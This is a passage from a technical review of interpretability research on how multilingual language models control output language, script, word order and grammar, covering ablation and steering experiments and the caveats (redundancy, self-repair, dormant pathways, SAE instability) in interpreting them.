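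A further test replaced each head's activation with its average over translations into another language. If a head responds to word order, then in a translation into French, an average from Vietnamese should change little, because both languages put the noun first. An average from German should push the model towards putting the adjective first. The results mostly followed this pattern, with little effect on the choice of language. However, the effects on word order were small, and weaker in Aya Expanse. In both Aya Expanse and Llama 3, they were absent when the original translation was into German.

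The heads' average activations were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different word orders. A search for units whose average activity matches typology could therefore miss these heads, even though they help control word order. Inserting the averages changed the output, so they must contain some usable information about word order. That information may occupy only a small part of each head's activation, in which case a similarity score over the whole vector would not detect it.

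#### Features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, searched layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B for SAE features that represent number, gender and tense in many languages. For 23 languages, they trained a classifier for each grammatical concept and identified the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were shared between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

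A feature counted as multilingual if it was among the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features from Llama 3 cut the classifiers' average performance to 61%, described in the paper as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%, so a small group accounted for most of the effect. But this test measures which features the classifiers rely on, and these may differ from the ones the model uses to write.

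To test the effect on the model's own output, researchers steered one feature at a time during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single feature was often enough to switch the tense, number or gender, and it rarely changed the other two. For some concepts, though, it was often not enough.

This is limited evidence that shared features can control grammar during generation. The team picked the features by hand, tried different strengths and used the best, which was often outside the feature's normal range. To judge whether the grammar had changed, they used the same type of classifier that had helped identify the features. Brinkmann and colleagues add that some features that strongly affected the classifiers did not have a similar effect on generation.

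### How the findings fit together

The positive results don't contradict the small effects that Verma and colleagues found, because the experiments involve different units. A plural feature that is active equally often in every language has the highest possible LAPE entropy, so LAPE would never select it. Its average activity would also be the same in every language, so it would have no typological alignment. Changing it could still switch the model's output from "is" to "are". The experiments on language-associated neurons therefore can't show whether the model uses shared grammatical features.

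The two kinds of experiment also use "typology" differently. Typological alignment measures whether differences in a unit's average activity between languages match differences in their grammar. Boguraev and colleagues used grammatical differences between languages to predict how well a signal transfers between them. Their signal marks singular and plural within each language and doesn't need to identify the language.

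One explanation for most of the findings is that models use partly separate components to choose the output language and to build the sentence. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the shuffling-overlap neurons in Gemma-2-2B, the output mixed scripts but remained fluent, so they conclude that these neurons aren't responsible for syntax. In contrast, the word-order heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse changed the order of words but had little influence on the output language.

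The separation is probably incomplete. The strongest word-order head in mGPT also affected the choice of language, and in Llama 3 the effects on word order and language peaked in the same layer for verbs and objects. None of these studies changed both kinds of component in one model and measured both outcomes. Llama-3-8B would be a natural choice for this test because three of the four studies used it.

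### Comparing invariance and alignment directly

To find out whether invariance or alignment better predicts causal importance, researchers need neurons that score high on one and low on the other. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose several dozen languages that the model understands, with at least two scripts among the languages of each major family where possible. Fix a short list of grammatical properties in advance, using only known values.
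2. Give each neuron a separate invariance score for romanization and for shuffling, based on how much its activity changes. Alter one language at a time.
3. Measure each neuron's alignment on whole language families left out of the fit, and compare it with scores from randomly reassigned language descriptions.
4. Form four groups that combine high or low invariance with high or low alignment. Match them in number, layer, typical activity and LAPE score.
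5. Apply the same intervention to every group, using average activations from languages that differ in the chosen property, and adjust it so that all groups change the residual stream by a similar amount.
6. Measure the output language, agreement and word order on sentence pairs, and perplexity. Compare each group with at least 19 matched random sets.

Comparing the two mixed groups would test whether invariance or alignment determines a neuron's importance. If invariance does, changing the invariant but poorly aligned neurons should do more damage than changing the aligned but sensitive ones. If alignment does, the result should be the reverse. The answer may also depend on which outcome is measured. Invariant neurons could matter more for the output language and aligned ones more for word order, which would support the idea of separate components.

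Aligned neurons that are sensitive to script may be rare, given the probing results in Llama-3.2-1B. If there are too few to form a group, the researchers could ablate many small random sets of neurons and use regression to estimate how much each score contributes to the damage. They should also run the test on neurons that LAPE doesn't select and on attention heads, because the strongest evidence for grammatical control comes from components that LAPE leaves out.

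## Judging claims about individual units

Most of the experiments described so far changed hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. If zeroing 500 Hindi neurons stops a model from answering in Hindi, that doesn't show that each of them controls Hindi. Ten of the 500 may cause the whole effect, or each may contribute a little. Testing the neurons one at a time doesn't settle this, because the effect of one neuron often depends on the others.

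### Why single effects don't add up

Suppose a model answers every Hindi question in Hindi, and this depends on two neurons, p and q. The table shows how far the share of Hindi answers falls after each ablation, in percentage points.

| How the model uses the neurons | Ablate p | Ablate q | Sum of single effects | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| It needs both | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
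| It uses p for 40% of questions and q for the rest | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

If either neuron is enough to produce the behaviour (the OR arrangement described earlier), a researcher who ablates them one at a time will wrongly dismiss both. If the model needs both (the AND arrangement), each looks responsible for the whole behaviour, and the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. The single effects add up to the joint effect only when the neurons work separately, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls an ADDER gate.

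Averaging each neuron's effect over both orders of removal makes the scores add up, but it gives each neuron 50 points in both the OR and the AND case. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can ablate both neurons and then restore one. Hindi returns if either neuron is enough, but not if the model needs both. Most methods for finding circuits rely on ablation alone, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* concludes that they cannot fully recover OR gates.

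According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), redundancy is common in neural networks, partly because a layer contains many neurons and some have similar effects on later components. Testing every combination of neurons soon becomes impractical, since 500 neurons form 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three.

### Selective units that do little

LAPE measures selectivity, and a selective unit need not be important. An early warning came from image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* gave each unit a selectivity index:

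selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The paper compared this index with the rise in loss after ablating each unit. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in networks that classify handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in networks that classify small photographs, so ablating the more selective units there tended to raise the loss less.

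An average over all classes can hide damage to a few of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that ablating one unit often did significant damage to a subset of classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. If one class in 100 loses 30 points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. An average over many languages could similarly hide the effect of ablating a Hindi neuron.

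Whether selective units seem important can also depend on how many are ablated at once. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which selective units seemed no more important than others when researchers ablated them one at a time, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they ablated many together. It attributes the difference to redundancy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites work in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones, and suggests that relying on single-unit ablation could explain why such studies disagree.

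For language neurons, the clearest evidence comes from a very small model, Pythia-70M. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on each neuron's activation alone to distinguish German text from English. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85. The team then replaced each neuron's activation with its average on English text. Most replacements had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language, but replacing the activation of neuron 669 in layer 3 raised the loss on German by more than 10%.

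Some of the 229 neurons were selective only briefly, and redundancy may have hidden the effects of others, since the team changed them one at a time. Neuron 669 allows a cleaner comparison because the team followed it through training. It already separated German from English with an F1 score of 0.9 at checkpoint 13. Yet ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the German loss by only 0.4%, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Its F1 score rose only slightly over training, to about 0.97, while the effect of ablating it grew at least 25-fold.

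### Units with several functions

Neuron 669 also has more than one function. To measure its direct effect on the output, Quirke and colleagues ablated it while holding all later layers at their normal activations. They found that it directly raises the scores of common German tokens and has almost no direct effect on common English ones. It also acts through later neurons that continue frequent three-token German sequences only when neuron 669 is active. Ablating it more than doubled the loss on a set of these sequences, but the team had chosen sequences that depended on the neuron.

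The later neurons respond only when they receive both the German signal and the start of a familiar sequence. Ablating either the German neuron or the neurons that recognize the sequence could make the prediction fail, so a failure after ablating one doesn't show that it alone produces the prediction. The rise in loss on ordinary German text combines the effects of a weaker preference for German words and a failure to complete German phrases, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

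*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows Pythia neurons that respond to a single language, but also one that responds to many unrelated word sequences. Ablating a neuron like the latter could harm a model's performance in a language for reasons unrelated to how the model chooses its output language.

A whole set of neurons can also have several functions. *Decodable But Not Detachable* selected neurons that were much more active on program code than on English, Spanish or Chinese text, and zeroed 2% of each model's neurons. Accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English fell by 16 to 24 points more than after zeroing random neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the Chinese set also lowered accuracy by 10 points more than zeroing the random set, while zeroing the Spanish set lowered it no more than the random set did. The "code neurons" are called that only because code activated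 them more than the other three kinds of text did.

### Compensation by later layers

Like the backup heads mentioned earlier, whole attention layers can partly compensate for one another, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found in models recalling facts. The compensation can be spread across many neurons. After one head was ablated in one of the models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the 1,000 final-layer neurons whose direct effects changed most accounted for only about half of the layer's total change.

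The word "repair" suggests that these neurons switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many are already working against the ablated signal in the intact model. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The team varied the signal in these core neurons, with λ = 1 for its normal value, λ = −1 for its value on the opposite statement and λ = 0 for the midpoint. They then measured how much later units contributed to the correct answer:

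E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a later unit has own = 1 and γ = −3. Normally it contributes −2, which counts against the correct answer. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. This change of 3 offsets part of the damage and looks like repair, but the same linear rule gives both values. The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 later units, and negative in 52 of those. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values well.

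The remaining 16 units had positive slopes, so they reinforced the core signal and gave less support when it was weakened. An ablation therefore measures the model's net loss, which may be smaller or larger than the neuron's direct contribution. In models with two core neurons, slightly disturbing both at once changed the later units by more than the sum of the separate effects. The weights of these later units promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, and other units may have a different mix of slopes. No one has yet shown that language neurons behave this way.

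### Steering through unused pathways

Steering can produce the expected output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third normally carries the signal from input to output. Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and we copy in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This adds (2, 2, 0), so h becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention produces exactly the output expected for an input of 5, but it does so by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, leaving the third unchanged.

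The same thing seemed to happen in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction inside one MLP layer that would reverse the model's information about which name came first. DAS adjusts a direction until copying a value along it changes the output as intended.

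| Activations copied from the other sentence | Reduction in the lead of the correct name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The part of the direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% |
| The part that doesn't affect the layer's output | 0% |

Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying one direction within it cut that answer's lead by almost half. Copying either part of that direction alone had a much smaller effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that copying the full direction activates a normally dormant pathway. Other researchers dispute this interpretation, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the toy network, the division into active, dormant and disconnected units depends on the choice of axes.

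Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying one part moves the output by 5 and copying the rest moves it by −2, copying everything moves it by 3. In such a case, the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it leaves out the part with the opposite effect, not because it isolates the concept better.

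A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour directions that use dormant pathways. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained on film reviews changed the model's answer three times as much as replacing the entire state just before the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A larger effect alone is not stronger evidence that a direction represents the concept, although these results don't show that every learned direction uses a dormant pathway.

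The same comparison would help in language experiments. A researcher who trains a Chinese direction should also copy in the whole residual stream from a matching Chinese prompt. If the direction produces more Chinese than the full copy does, some of its effect probably comes from the way it was trained. The grammatical directions that Boguraev and colleagues trained need this check too. Srivastav avoided this particular bias by selecting the language axis using only activations.

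Steering with a direction also provides little evidence about the individual neurons that contribute to it. Wu and colleagues found that holding the most selective single neurons for a concept at a high value degraded the text without introducing the concept, while a direction built from the whole activation did introduce it.

### Features that depend on the SAE

A single SAE feature may also not reappear when the SAE is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across runs. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active varied more across runs than an older type that penalizes activity.

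The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama-3.2-1B have the same number of features and limit how many are active at once, so some of their language features might not recur either. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that unstable features mostly activate rarely, in response to particular surface forms, and have weak individual effects. Andrylie and colleagues excluded rarely active features, so their language features may be more stable than average.

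Gerasimov and colleagues also found that separate runs can recover the same small subspace but divide it differently. One SAE might have a feature for Hindi and another for Devanagari, while a second SAE has two features that each combine the language and the script. Removing both features would have the same effect in either SAE, but removing only one would not. A claim about the pair is therefore safer than a claim about "the Hindi feature", unless a second SAE also has that feature.

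### Attention heads that act together

Attention heads provide a detailed example of a set that works when its smaller subsets fail. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, searched for heads that control whether Llama-3.1-8B writes Hindi in Devanagari or in Latin letters. They ran 50 sentence pairs through the model, one version in each script, and copied each head's activation from one version to the other. For every head, they measured the change in

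m = ln P(Devanagari token) − ln P(Latin token)

where each probability is the total for tokens that begin in that script. When they copied from Devanagari to Latin, a few heads in layers 20 to 30 raised m strongly, by up to about 2, while most did almost nothing.

Gurgurov and colleagues then tested groups of heads on 70 new prompts. Copying the top five heads at the first generated token changed the output from Latin letters to Devanagari in 36% of cases, and copying them at every token did so in 100%. Copying only the top two, the top three or any pair among the five mostly failed to change the script, as did copying five random heads. They infer that the change requires the heads in layers 20 and 24 as well as the other three.

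As with the French SAE features, effects that simply add up could produce the jump from 0% to 100%, so the jump doesn't show that the heads depend on one another. If m is −4 on a romanized prompt and each head adds 1, three heads leave it at −1 and the model still writes Latin letters, while five raise it to 1 and the model switches to Devanagari. Measuring m for each group, instead of counting the switches, would show whether the real heads interact.

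The result at the first token may have occurred because the copied activations often failed to change that token, or because the model started in Devanagari and then went back to Latin letters. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the heads influence the script throughout the response. Counting the scripts of the first and later tokens separately would show which explanation is right.

#### The reverse direction

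Copying activations from Latin to Devanagari revealed no comparable group of heads with strong effects. The map of single-head effects has no clear peaks, and its scale runs only to 0.3 instead of 2. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that many parts of the model contribute to Latin output. But copying the activations of five heads at every token switched 77% of the responses to Latin letters, compared with 4% when they copied only at the first token. Heads whose individual effects look negligible can therefore cause a large change when their activations are copied together at every token.

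The heads are sufficient to change the script under sustained copying, but they are seldom necessary for the model to keep writing Devanagari. When the team zeroed the top ten heads on Devanagari prompts, only 20% of the responses switched to Latin letters. The other 80% stayed in a native script, so other components can usually keep the script unchanged.

Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also changed the script in most of the other languages tested, such as Russian and Greek. This suggests that they control script more than any particular language. But the script counts miss some changes of language. In one example, a Marathi request for a short story normally got a Marathi answer. After the intervention, the answer was in Latin letters, as intended, but in Hindi.

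#### Why neurons may still matter

These experiments don't show that the heads compute which script to use. If neurons in earlier layers detect Devanagari, a head could carry their signal to the position where the model picks the next token. Copying the head's activation would then copy the neurons' signal. Gurgurov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

A researcher could test the idea by ablating the Hindi neurons in the layers before these heads and measuring whether the heads' activations change. The researcher could then restore only the heads' normal activations. If Devanagari returns, the heads carry a signal that depends on the neurons. Neurons in later layers could also respond to the heads, so finding an effect in one type of component doesn't rule out a role for the other.

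### How the training data are divided

A model's training text may make some groups of units easier to separate than others. *Decodable But Not Detachable* compared English, Spanish, Chinese and code with four broad groups of academic subjects in three models. It measured the share of each neuron's activity that came from each kind of text. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one language or in code. None had that much in one subject, although a classifier could identify the subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy.

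Ablation gave similar results. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for a language or for code raised the loss on that text by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 more than zeroing random neurons did, and hardly changed the loss on the others. Zeroing neurons selective for an academic subject lowered accuracy on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on other subjects. The paper concludes that separable groups of neurons form only where the training data fall into parts with different tokens. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, whereas biology and physics questions share much of their vocabulary and grammar.

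This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training models. Languages and subjects also differ in other ways, and the paper measures damage by loss for languages but by accuracy for subjects. A better test would train small models on the same content but with different tokens. One model could use a shared vocabulary for biology and physics, while another could use separate tokens for each subject. If separable neurons appeared only in the second model, the separate tokens would be the likely cause.

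The small overlap between language sets, which the paper also emphasizes, is weak evidence that the sets are functionally separate, because the selection method makes small overlap likely. A neuron with 60% of its activity on Chinese can have at most 40% on Spanish, so it will seldom rank near the top for both. The subject sets also barely overlap, even though they aren't functionally separate. The damage after ablation is much better evidence, despite two weaknesses. The random control uses only one fixed set, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much of the maximum damage 2% of neurons account for (about 94% in one place and 72% in another).

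Even clearly separable sets don't justify claims about their individual members. Zeroing the Chinese set in Mistral-7B raised the Chinese loss by 8.58 more than the random control did, but this doesn't show how the effect is distributed among the set's roughly 9,000 neurons.

### Wording the claims

The wording of a claim should match the intervention. The examples below assume that the researcher also names the model, the prompts and the replacement value.

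| Evidence | Justified claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | "Among the languages tested, this neuron is most active on Hindi." | "This neuron makes the model write Hindi." |
| Ablation of a set, with matched controls | "Ablating these 500 neurons together stopped most Hindi answers, and ablating matched random sets did not." | "Each of these neurons is necessary for Hindi." |
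| Ablation of one unit, with an effect | "With the rest of the model intact, ablating this neuron reduced Hindi answers by 20 points." | "This neuron produces 20% of the model's Hindi." |
| Ablation of one unit, without an effect | "Ablating this neuron alone had no measurable effect on the share of Hindi answers." | "The model does not use this neuron." |
| Steering, with matched controls | "Adding this direction at layer 18 is enough to switch these answers to Chinese." | "The model normally uses this direction to choose Chinese." |

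For an SAE feature, the claim should also identify the SAE.

A researcher needs more than one of these tests to show that a single neuron helps control the output language. Ablating the neuron should change the language without simply damaging the text. Restoring it while the rest of its set stays ablated would show whether it can work without the others, and raising its activation within the normal range would show whether it can change the language on other prompts. Neuron 669 in Pythia-70M has a large effect for a single neuron, but that effect was measured as a rise in loss on existing German text. This is evidence that the neuron helps the model predict German, but it doesn't show that the neuron affects whether the model writes in German.
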